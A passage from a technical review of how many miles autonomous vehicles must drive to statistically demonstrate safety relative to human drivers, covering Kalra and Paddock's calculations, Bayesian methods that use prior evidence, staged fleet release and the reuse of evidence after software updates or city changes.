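With 95 percent confidence and a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is −0.0000000109, so the fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death. In Kalra and Paddock's example, 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

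When $R$ is tiny, $\ln(1-R)$ is nearly $-R$, so at 95 percent confidence the distance needed is about $3/R$. This is the stopping rule from ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues use to set validation targets. A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many miles, so a company would need about 2.7 billion miles without a death to show that a vehicle is ten times as safe as human drivers.

The required distance also depends on the confidence level. The distance needed to demonstrate the human fatality rate rises to 422 million miles at 99 percent confidence and falls to 64 million at 50 percent, a level that car makers sometimes use for components. But a vehicle exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the 50 percent test half the time.

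Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no deaths would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean a 95 percent probability that the vehicle is safe enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the vehicle was to be safe before the test. Suppose companies submit 100 designs, of which 10 never kill anyone and 90 are very slightly worse than human drivers. The 10 good designs pass, and so do 4 or 5 of the others, so almost a third of the designs that pass are worse than human drivers.

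*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the distances required under the two meanings differ by only one mile if the assessor starts by treating every death rate from zero to one per mile as equally likely. Nobody believes that about a car, since it implies a 50% chance that the car kills someone at least once every two miles on average. Assessors with more realistic starting beliefs may need more or fewer miles.

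Safe vehicles can also fail the test by chance. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. Testers can make the test fairer by deciding in advance to allow one death, but they then need about 435 million miles for the same confidence. The fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still fail more than two times out of three.

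### Measuring the death rate and beating human drivers

Any large fleet will probably kill someone eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it must drive before anyone can measure its death rate precisely. If a fleet has $x$ deaths, chance alone makes that count vary by about $\sqrt{x}$ in either direction. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{x}$ deaths each way. To make that margin a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the count, the fleet needs

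$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad n = \frac{x}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the fleet's death rate per mile. For a margin of 20 percent, $x$ is 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars. For a margin of 10 percent, the figures are 384 deaths and 35 billion miles. A safer fleet takes longer to reach the same number of deaths. If it were ten times as safe as human drivers, it would need 88 billion miles for the 20 percent margin.

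A regulator may not need a precise rate, only good evidence that it is lower than the human rate $H$. The number of miles for that is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of passing a fleet that is no better than human drivers, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing one that is better. The power of the test is $1-\beta$. The $z$ terms are the corresponding quantiles of the standard normal distribution. If $\alpha$ is 5 percent, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842 for a power of 80 percent and zero for 50 percent.

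If the fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate by a fraction $A$, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2}\cdot\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{H}$$

For a fleet that is 20 percent safer, this gives about 5 billion miles at 50 percent power and 11 billion at 80 percent. Both figures appear in the journal article and in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report of the same year, so people who quote different figures are using the same study with different power. At 5 billion miles, the test would fail half the time to show that a fleet really was 20 percent safer. Because $A$ is squared, small improvements take far more miles to detect, and a fleet that is 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles at 80 percent power.

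Even the 11 billion miles would show only that the fleet was safer than human drivers, not that it was at least 20 percent safer. To show that, the fleet would have to actually be more than 20 percent safer. By the same formula, a fleet that was 40 percent safer would need about 8.5 billion miles to show that it was at least 20 percent safer.

The table applies the formulas to the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used. They gave the 50 percent power figure only for deaths, but their formula also gives the other two figures.

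| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower (50 percent power) | 5 billion | 70 million | 28 million |
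| The same, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and reported crashes about 170 times as common, so the distances needed to demonstrate injury and crash rates are shorter by the same factors. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That exceeds every distance in the injury and crash columns, although the 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's example would need nine years to drive that far.

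The formula for beating human drivers underestimates the miles that very safe vehicles need, because it relies on an approximation that works well only when the fleet has more than about 30 events. For a fleet that is 90 percent safer than human drivers, it gives 70 million miles at 80 percent power, but even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to reach 95 percent confidence. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles, with at most one death allowed. For a fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers, the exact figure is 1.8 billion miles, compared with 1.1 billion from the formula.

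A regulator could reduce the distance by accepting weaker proof. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which shows only that the fleet is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. If the regulator would tolerate a death rate up to 10 percent above the human one, and the fleet is really 20 percent safer, the distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. That is still far too long for a test before release, and the regulator would have to defend a rule that might admit vehicles slightly less safe than human drivers.

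The human death rate varies by year and state, although all these figures are calculated as if it were known and fixed. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the death-free distance needed to demonstrate a matching rate ranges from about 640 million miles in Rhode Island to 190 million in New Mexico.

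Chance has little effect on the human rate for the whole country, because random variation in 36,640 deaths is only about half a percent. It can have a large effect in a single city. Washington, D.C., had 47 road deaths in 2024 and an estimated 25 in 2025, and its death rate fell from 1.37 to 0.75. Researchers who compare a fleet with such a small place have to allow for uncertainty in both the human rate and the fleet's rate, which takes still more miles.

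### The limits that software engineers described in 1993

Aviation engineers had run into the same problem long before. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once per 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

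Butler and Finelli called a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once per 10 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's study is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, so human driving falls just short of ultrareliable. The limit in the EU footnote is exactly at the threshold, and a vehicle ten times as safe as human drivers would be well within the ultrareliable range.

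Companies can run many cars at once, which is a big advantage over aircraft. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten copies on test. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis driving around the clock would complete the 30 million hours needed to test the EU limit in about four months. But putting 10,000 driverless cars on public roads amounts to releasing them, so the company would be exposing the public to the risk in order to measure it.

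Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an experiment they cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

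The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could then test each version for a feasible time and multiply the failure rates. However, when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which would again take impossibly long.

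The same reasoning applies to a car with cameras and laser sensors. If each kind of sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the car misses one in 100 million only if the two kinds fail independently. Heavy fog could easily affect both.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), expressed the limit as a prediction. If an observer starts with no particular view of the failure rate, and a system has run for a time $t$ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time $s$ without failing is

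$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

If test results are the only evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. A fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. For a 95 percent chance of no deaths in the next 100 million miles, it would need to have driven 1.9 billion miles without one. An observer can be more optimistic only with evidence from outside the test, such as details of the design.

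### What the calculations assume

The mileage formulas assume that every mile has the same chance of a death and that no mile affects another. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can undermine both assumptions. Zhao and colleagues consider these assumptions an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but they are referring to a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions.

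**Constant rate and representative roads.** A mile downtown at night is plainly more dangerous than a mile on an empty suburban road. This matters less than it might seem. If mile $i$ has risk $p_i$, the chance of no deaths in the whole test is

$$\prod_i (1-p_i) \approx e^{-\sum_i p_i}$$

The result depends only on the total risk, so the formula still works with the average rate, provided the test has the same mix of conditions as later service. Suppose a vehicle kills 0.5 people per 100 million miles in the suburbs and 5 downtown. If the company drives 90 percent of its test miles in the suburbs and the rest downtown, the average is 0.95, which is below the human rate. If half the miles in service are then downtown, the average rises to 2.75, two and a half times the human rate.

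A company could also deliberately choose easy roads. In 2015, interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic but had only about 12 percent of fatal crashes. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require engineers to argue that their test routes adequately cover the dangerous situations the vehicle may meet, including unknown ones, for which the argument is hard to make. Kalra and Paddock used national crash rates because they were considering vehicles that can drive anywhere. For a Level 4 vehicle, the human crash rate has to come from driving within the vehicle's operational design domain.

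Outsiders may not know the exact mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* used published milestones and each city's share of the total to estimate that Waymo drove about 116 million miles in four cities, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million. Across that range, the rate of reported incidents varies from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles, before accounting for random variation.

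**Independent miles.** Robotaxis repeatedly drive the same streets with the same software. If a car passes a junction safely on Monday, passing it safely again on Tuesday may add little evidence. In an extreme case, a 275-million-mile test might consist of 27.5 million distinct miles, each driven ten times with the same outcome. A clean record would then give 26 percent confidence instead of 95 percent.

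Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a nuclear plant's protection system. Assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because a system with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the assumption sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes causes an error too large to ignore. A record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with some, possibly because an unbroken run of successes may mean that the tests were all alike.

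Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the miles driven by a robotaxi fleet depend on one another. Different weather, traffic and pedestrians make two trips along the same street less alike than two runs of a computer program, so the extreme example probably exaggerates the problem. But a power cut or a snowstorm can cause the same difficulty for hundreds of cars on the same day. If a test included no such event, all the cars' records would have the same gap.

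**Unchanged software.** Companies keep changing their vehicles during testing. The journal version of *Driving to safety* added this to the reasons its distances might be too short. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles a year and receives a major update every two months, so each version drives about 42 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, this shows with 95 percent confidence that the version's death rate is at most 7.2 per 100 million miles, which is over six times the human rate.

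Adding up the miles of all six versions gives a much better figure, but only if the older miles are still evidence about the newest version. Zhao and colleagues point out that a death is likely to lead to a redesign, which could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. They add that the total might still be meaningful if a simple backup system prevents most deaths by stopping the car safely, because the overall death rate might then stay roughly constant while the main driving software changes. This would require the backup to work equally well with each new version, but changing the main software also changes which of its mistakes the backup has to catch.

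### Objections to counting deaths

Soon after the RAND report appeared, engineers on a system safety mailing list discussed whether deaths were the right measure. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead. Seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes in driverless cars from becoming fatal, and about a million miles without a crash would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the cars match human drivers. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), under the same title, replied that this holds only if the cars encounter the same conditions as often as the human drivers do.

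Bishop's argument is stronger for passengers than for pedestrians, who have neither seat belts nor airbags. Critics of the RAND calculation argue more generally that because rates of minor crashes, injuries and deaths tend to rise and fall together, a vehicle that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. If so, evidence about deaths starts to accumulate long before the fleet has driven 275 million miles.

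The strength of this argument depends on how deadly the fleet's crashes are:

$$\text{deaths per mile} = \text{crashes per mile} \times \text{deaths per crash}$$

If a fleet has 80 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, its death rate is higher than theirs only if its average crash is more than five times as deadly, which would be surprising on city streets. But if it has only 20 percent fewer crashes, the death rates are equal once its average crash is 25 percent more deadly, and this could easily happen if the company began driving on faster roads.

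Data on human drivers show that minor crashes can be a poor guide to deaths. Distraction played a much larger part than alcohol in Goodall's crash data, but Kalra and Paddock report the opposite for fatal crashes, with alcohol a factor in 41 percent and distraction in 10 percent. A technology that removed only distraction would therefore reduce total crashes much more than deaths, and one that removed only drunk driving would do the reverse. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) finds that fatal and non-fatal crash rates can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, depending on the situation. The number of minor crashes that corresponds to one death therefore depends heavily on which situations the vehicle handles badly.

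*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, in which the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below the human rate and the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 percent below it. The reduction was larger for injury crashes, so an estimate that assumed equal reductions would have understated the improvement. This supports the critics on the direction of the relationship but not on its exact form, and most of the injuries were far from fatal. So a low crash rate is evidence of a low death rate, especially if the difference from human drivers is large and also appears in serious crashes. But it can't give a precise equivalent to the 275 million miles, because nobody knows the number of deaths per crash for a new kind of driver.

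Kalra and Paddock included the more common events, injuries and crashes, in their table. They concluded that a company could feasibly compare crash rates, though this might take years, but could not show a low death rate before release. The critics are right that people who quote only "hundreds of millions of miles" leave out the finding about crash rates.

Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, but the formula should count fatal crashes, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent. The objection is valid, but correcting for it makes the task harder. In 2015, about 32,000 fatal crashes killed about 35,000 people in the United States. With that ratio, the required distance without a fatal crash rises from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

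Critics have also proposed replacing miles with hours or the number of junctions crossed, since a mile of motorway is a poor test of a car meant for cities. The formula works with any unit for which the human rate is known. Counting junctions would remove some of the incentive to collect easy miles, but comparing the car with human drivers on the same roads at the same times of day addresses the same problem, and some cities already have the data to do this.

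A deeper complaint is that an autonomous vehicle's failure rate isn't constant, because engineers can correct a fault in every car after a single crash. They can also ground the whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers. Both points are true, and they are good reasons to start with a small fleet. But grounding a fleet limits the harm from unsafe vehicles and doesn't show that any vehicle is safe. A correction may lower the death rate, but nobody can know by how much until the corrected vehicles have driven enough miles, and it can introduce new faults.

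The critics add that regulators should worry about rejecting safe vehicles as well as approving dangerous ones. Kalra and Paddock's calculation already accounts for that error, and guarding against it raises the required mileage from 5 billion to 11 billion. A regulator who gives it more weight must either allow a larger fleet on the road during the test or accept a greater chance of approving a bad vehicle.

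## Combining road miles with earlier evidence and software updates

Before an autonomous vehicle carries passengers without a human driver, its developers have usually tested it in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver. The requirement of 275 million miles without a death does not account for this testing. A regulator who counted the earlier tests as evidence could ask for fewer miles, but would have to decide how much weight to give them.

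Bayesian statistics is the standard tool for combining earlier evidence with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before the road test. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results. Nobody has enough evidence for a complete prior, however. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 90 percent confident that this vehicle kills no more than about one person per billion miles", but not a whole curve showing how likely each rate is. People often fill the gap with a mathematically convenient curve. This does little harm when the data contain many failures, because the data outweigh the prior, but when there are no deaths or only one, the choice of curve can determine the conclusion.

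### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior belief that the evidence supports. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the vehicle after the test. If that confidence is still high enough, the assessor can accept the vehicle without justifying a full prior distribution. Researchers had used the method for nuclear plant protection systems, among others, before Zhao and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles in 2019.

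Suppose that developers aimed for a vehicle ten times as safe as human drivers, with 1.09 deaths per billion miles, and that the assessor is 90 percent confident that the vehicle is at least this safe. The road test has to support the weaker claim that the vehicle is no more deadly than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior contains only two rates. It puts the 90 percent at exactly 1.09 deaths per billion miles, the worst rate that fits the assessor's statement, and the other 10 percent just above the human rate. A vehicle barely worse than human drivers is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to detect, because a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone early in the test, so a clean record would soon rule it out.

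Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence, $r_1$ the lower rate and $r_2$ the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after $n$ miles without a death is

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-r_1)^n}{\theta(1-r_1)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r_2)^n}$$

Because both rates are tiny, solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{r_2-r_1}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

With $\theta$ at 0.9 and $C$ at 0.95, the logarithm is $\ln(19/9)$, or 0.747. The difference between the rates is 9.81 × 10⁻⁹, so the vehicle has to drive about 76 million miles.

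The calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before the test, the odds that the vehicle met its goal are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A vehicle with the lower rate has a 92 percent chance of driving 76 million miles without a death, and a vehicle with the higher rate has a 44 percent chance. The first chance is 2.1 times the second, so a test without a death multiplies the odds by 2.1, which is just enough to raise them to 19 to 1. The earlier evidence had already reduced the assessor's doubt to 10 percent, and the road test only halves it to 5.

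Without a prior, 95 percent confidence requires 275 million miles, although "95 percent confidence" has a different meaning in that calculation. An assessor with 56 percent prior confidence would also need about 275 million miles, and one with less would need more. The table shows the total distance needed for 95 percent confidence, in millions of miles.

| Prior confidence that the goal was met | No deaths | One death, same two rates | One death, least favourable prior |
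|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 76 | 311 | 1,555 |
| 50 percent | 300 | 535 | 1,757 |
| 10 percent | 524 | 759 | 1,958 |

A death is ten times as likely per mile in the worse vehicle, so if the two rates stay fixed, one death divides the odds that the vehicle met the goal by ten. The total distance needed then rises from 76 million to 311 million miles. But after a death, these are no longer the least favourable rates, because the assessor said only that the rate was probably 1.09 per billion miles *or lower*. A sceptic can suppose that any vehicle that met the goal would be almost perfect, so a death would nearly prove that this vehicle didn't meet it.

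Zhao and colleagues limit this scepticism by setting a floor on the death rate of one per quadrillion miles (10⁻¹⁵ per mile), on the grounds that a tyre or an engine can always fail. All the traffic in the United States would take about 300 years to cover that distance. With this floor, the total is 1.56 billion miles, about 20 times the distance for a clean record. The total depends heavily on the floor, and would fall to about 500 million miles if the assessor could justify one death per 10 billion miles.

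### What the method can and cannot show

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter goal in their example, a vehicle a hundred times as safe as human drivers. To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, the vehicle needs 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence is 90 percent, or 476 million if it is 10 percent. Making the goal ten times stricter reduces the 76 million miles by only 7 million, because nearly all the driving is needed to rule out a vehicle slightly worse than human drivers.

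The saving also shrinks as the claim approaches the goal, and eventually the prior increases the distance required. In the first example, where the goal is ten times human safety, the vehicle needs about 690 million miles to show that it is five times as safe as human drivers, half the distance required without a prior. To show that it is nine times as safe, it needs 6.2 billion miles, compared with 2.5 billion without a prior. No distance is enough to show that it is more than ten times as safe, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal.

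The demonstration becomes infeasible again if the fleet causes deaths. Zhao and colleagues (2020) considered a fleet with 43 deaths, about the number expected in 5 billion miles at a rate 20 percent below the human one. With 90 percent prior confidence in the stricter goal, the fleet would have to drive 79 billion miles to show that its rate was that low. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, it would need 6.4 billion. After a single death, showing a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles. The 79 billion figure is partly due to the floor. The data would normally outweigh the prior after 43 deaths, but under the least favourable prior a good vehicle would still hardly ever kill anyone.

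The method's practical value therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90 percent confidence before the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple backup system that can stop the car, because engineers can verify a simple program much more thoroughly than a neural network. The assessor would then ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as expected. Few such systems exist for autonomous vehicles, and Zhao and colleagues say the support for such strong prior confidence still needs research.

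An inflated prior makes the resulting confidence too high, even though the rest of the method is cautious. If only half of such vehicles actually meet the goal, 76 million clean miles justify 68 percent confidence in the worst case, rather than 95 percent. The mathematics protects against details that the assessor added to the prior without evidence, but it can't correct a prior that was wrong to begin with.

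Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the question being asked. The prior that gives the highest average failure rate is not the one that gives the lowest confidence that the rate is below a limit, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give the worst case for another question, whether software will work correctly the next several times it has to act. To be 99 percent sure that it will work the next 46 times, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 successes in a row. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the number rises about tenfold, to 46,861.

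### Releasing a fleet in stages

A company that cannot yet show that its vehicles will be safe for their whole service life may be able to show that a few of them will probably operate safely for the next few months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this to plan the release of a fleet, with each period of safe operation justifying somewhat more. They call the amount of further operation that the record supports the "confidence horizon".

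In the simplest version, the assessor states one number, the probability $P$ that the driving system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. A mishap can be a death, a crash or any other event the assessor chooses. If the fleet has completed $T$ trips without one, the chance that it will complete another $S$ trips safely is at least

$$\min_q \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T+S}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T}}$$

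where $q$ is the chance of a mishap per trip if the system does have a fault. The minimum picks out the most troublesome fault, one rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up soon. The result depends on $S/T$, the ratio of future to past operation. To be 95 percent confident about as many trips as the fleet has already made, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 82 percent. For five times as many trips, it has to be 92 percent. With a $P$ of 50 percent, the chance that a clean record will last as long again is at least 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for an observer with no view about the system.

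A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster because more cars share the same allowance of trips. Suppose the record supports five times as much operation as the fleet has completed. One safe year then supports the next five if the number of cars is constant, but only about the next year and a half if new cars join at a steady rate. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, a fleet has a horizon of 7.2 years after five years of steady growth. When the company then quadruples production, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes three years to recover.

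Their example for ordinary roads starts with a single test car that drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, which is almost the same as zero over such short distances. If the assessor wants 90 percent confidence of no mishap, each stage can include three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. After one safe month the company can run three cars for a month, and then nine cars. After the third month, the fleet has completed 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars.

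Those 39 car-months come to about 240,000 miles, so a small company can manage the distances in the plan. But if a mishap means a death, the promise is weak, because even a fleet with 40 times the human death rate would have a 90 percent chance of driving 240,000 miles without killing anyone. Staged release limits the expected harm in each stage, but it doesn't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers until the stages add up to a very long distance.

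The plan also fails after a single mishap, which disproves the claim that the system is faultless and removes all the confidence built on that claim. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be a strong warning. Later it becomes a problem, because even an acceptably safe vehicle will eventually have an accident. If the acceptable rate is one accident per 100 million kilometres, a fleet with exactly that rate has a 10 percent chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50 percent chance within 70 million. Ordinary statistics can be used once there have been many accidents, but the method doesn't cover the period between the first accident and that point.

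### Who bears the early risk

Bishop and colleagues call the decision to operate such a system a "gamble". The company makes the decision, perhaps with a regulator's permission, but pedestrians and other drivers in the test city share the danger without having agreed to it. Much of the benefit will go to people who ride in the improved cars later or live elsewhere.

The usual defence is that there is no other way to get the evidence, and that a small fleet can do only limited harm. A safety driver can reduce the danger further in the first stages. This defence is fairly strong if the prior confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the public takes a larger risk than the calculation shows. In the nine-car example, if the assessor should have been 50 percent confident rather than 80, the chance of a mishap in the next stage could be as high as 30 percent instead of 10. The company has an interest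 in a higher confidence level, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the level.

A limit on total mishaps would also still allow risk to shift from one group to another, which is a concern for Koopman and Widen. A staged release could set a separate limit for each exposed group, but then each stage would have to be shorter or the prior confidence higher.

### After an update or in a new city

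Waymo added about 29 million driverless miles between the end of 2025 and February 2026, according to figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. At that pace, a fleet would cover 76 million miles in about five months or less. The company may well update the software or enter a new city before the test is over, so these changes are a bigger obstacle than the distance.

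Standard methods assume a constant failure rate. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that, under these methods, any change to the vehicle or its surroundings therefore invalidates the old evidence. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) makes the same point about updates, for both simulated and real miles. For example, retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations where the engineers did not intend any change. Moving to a new city changes how often the car meets each kind of danger, even though the software stays the same.

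Software usually improves over time, but the failure rate can fall on average even if one release is bad, and the vehicle on the road always runs the latest release, which may be the bad one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a trend of improvement cannot support a claim about the failure rate on its own, and that every version needs some road testing.

But starting from zero each time would waste a great deal of evidence, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a compromise in 2020. They added a second statement to the assessor's prior, a probability $\phi$ that the new version, or the same version in the new city, is no worse than before. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles.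 If $\phi$ is 99 percent, it needs 19 million. If $\phi$ is 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed from scratch.

In the last result, the assessor needs more miles despite having more evidence because the prior confidence in the new version is weaker. The assessor started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met its safety goal, but has no such direct estimate for the new version, only an 80 percent chance that it is at least as good as its predecessor. Zhao and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, additional clean miles by the old version *reduce* confidence in the new one. This happens because the least favourable prior includes a small possibility that the old version is nearly perfect while the new one is worse than human drivers, and a very long clean record by the old version makes that combination more likely.

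Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues removed this effect with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability $\phi$, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, *however safe the old one was*. This is plausible if the change only adds protection. For example, if engineers add an independent monitor whose interventions can only prevent accidents, the new car fails only in situations where the old car also failed. The probability is still below 100 percent because the engineers may have misunderstood what the monitor does.

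Under this assumption, more old miles always help, but only up to a limit. As the old record grows without end, the guaranteed confidence in the new version after $n$ miles of its own approaches

$$\frac{\phi(1-r_1)^{n}}{\phi(1-r_1)^{n} + (1-\phi)(1-r_2)^{n}}$$

This is the formula from the first example with $\phi$ in place of the prior confidence. The expression equals $\phi$ before the new version has driven any miles, so the old miles can never make an assessor more confident in the new version than in the update being harmless. With the rates from the first example, an assessor who is 90 percent sure the update is harmless still needs 76 million new miles, even with unlimited old miles, while one who is at least 95 percent sure may need none.

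Even if $\phi$ is high for each update, confidence that none did harm falls as updates accumulate. If a company releases six updates a year, the assessor is 99 percent sure that each does no harm, and mistakes are independent, the probability that none did harm is 94 percent after a year, just below the target. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave sequences of updates to later work. They also note that some updates aim to improve performance instead of safety. An update that makes a hesitant car more assertive may please passengers, but it gives no reason to assume that the car is at least as safe as before.

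The newest work on this problem, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), deals only with changed surroundings, such as when a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter continues there in spring. In its numerical example, difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. Under these assumptions, a thousand failure-free winter situations replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer situations, the winter record raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter driving adds almost nothing.

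That is a modest gain for a favourable case, in which the car and streets are the same and the weather is better. A company moving from Phoenix to a city with snow could not assume that the new conditions were no worse. Even in the example, the step from 14 percent and 9 percent to 90 percent confidence is a judgement, not a calculation.

Insurers have to set a price for a new city even when the evidence is inadequate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* pools 648 Waymo crashes from four cities. It gives each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, and the pooled record gets the rest. With a weight of 0.3, a city with twice the average crash rate would get an estimate about 23 percent above average. The model allows the risk to change abruptly with each software release, and allows the same release to do well in one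 city and badly in another. Pooling works well for prices because an insurer can balance an error in one city against an error in another. It is less suitable for safety decisions because it gives a best estimate, and a regulator may want a cautious one.

### Failures recorded without their type

All these methods treat a failure as a single kind of event. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that this can produce overconfident claims even with conservative Bayesian inference.

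Their example is a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when the plan was safe (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a false negative). A log may record only that the monitor failed. The type of failure is hard to record because an intervention changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nothing goes wrong, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

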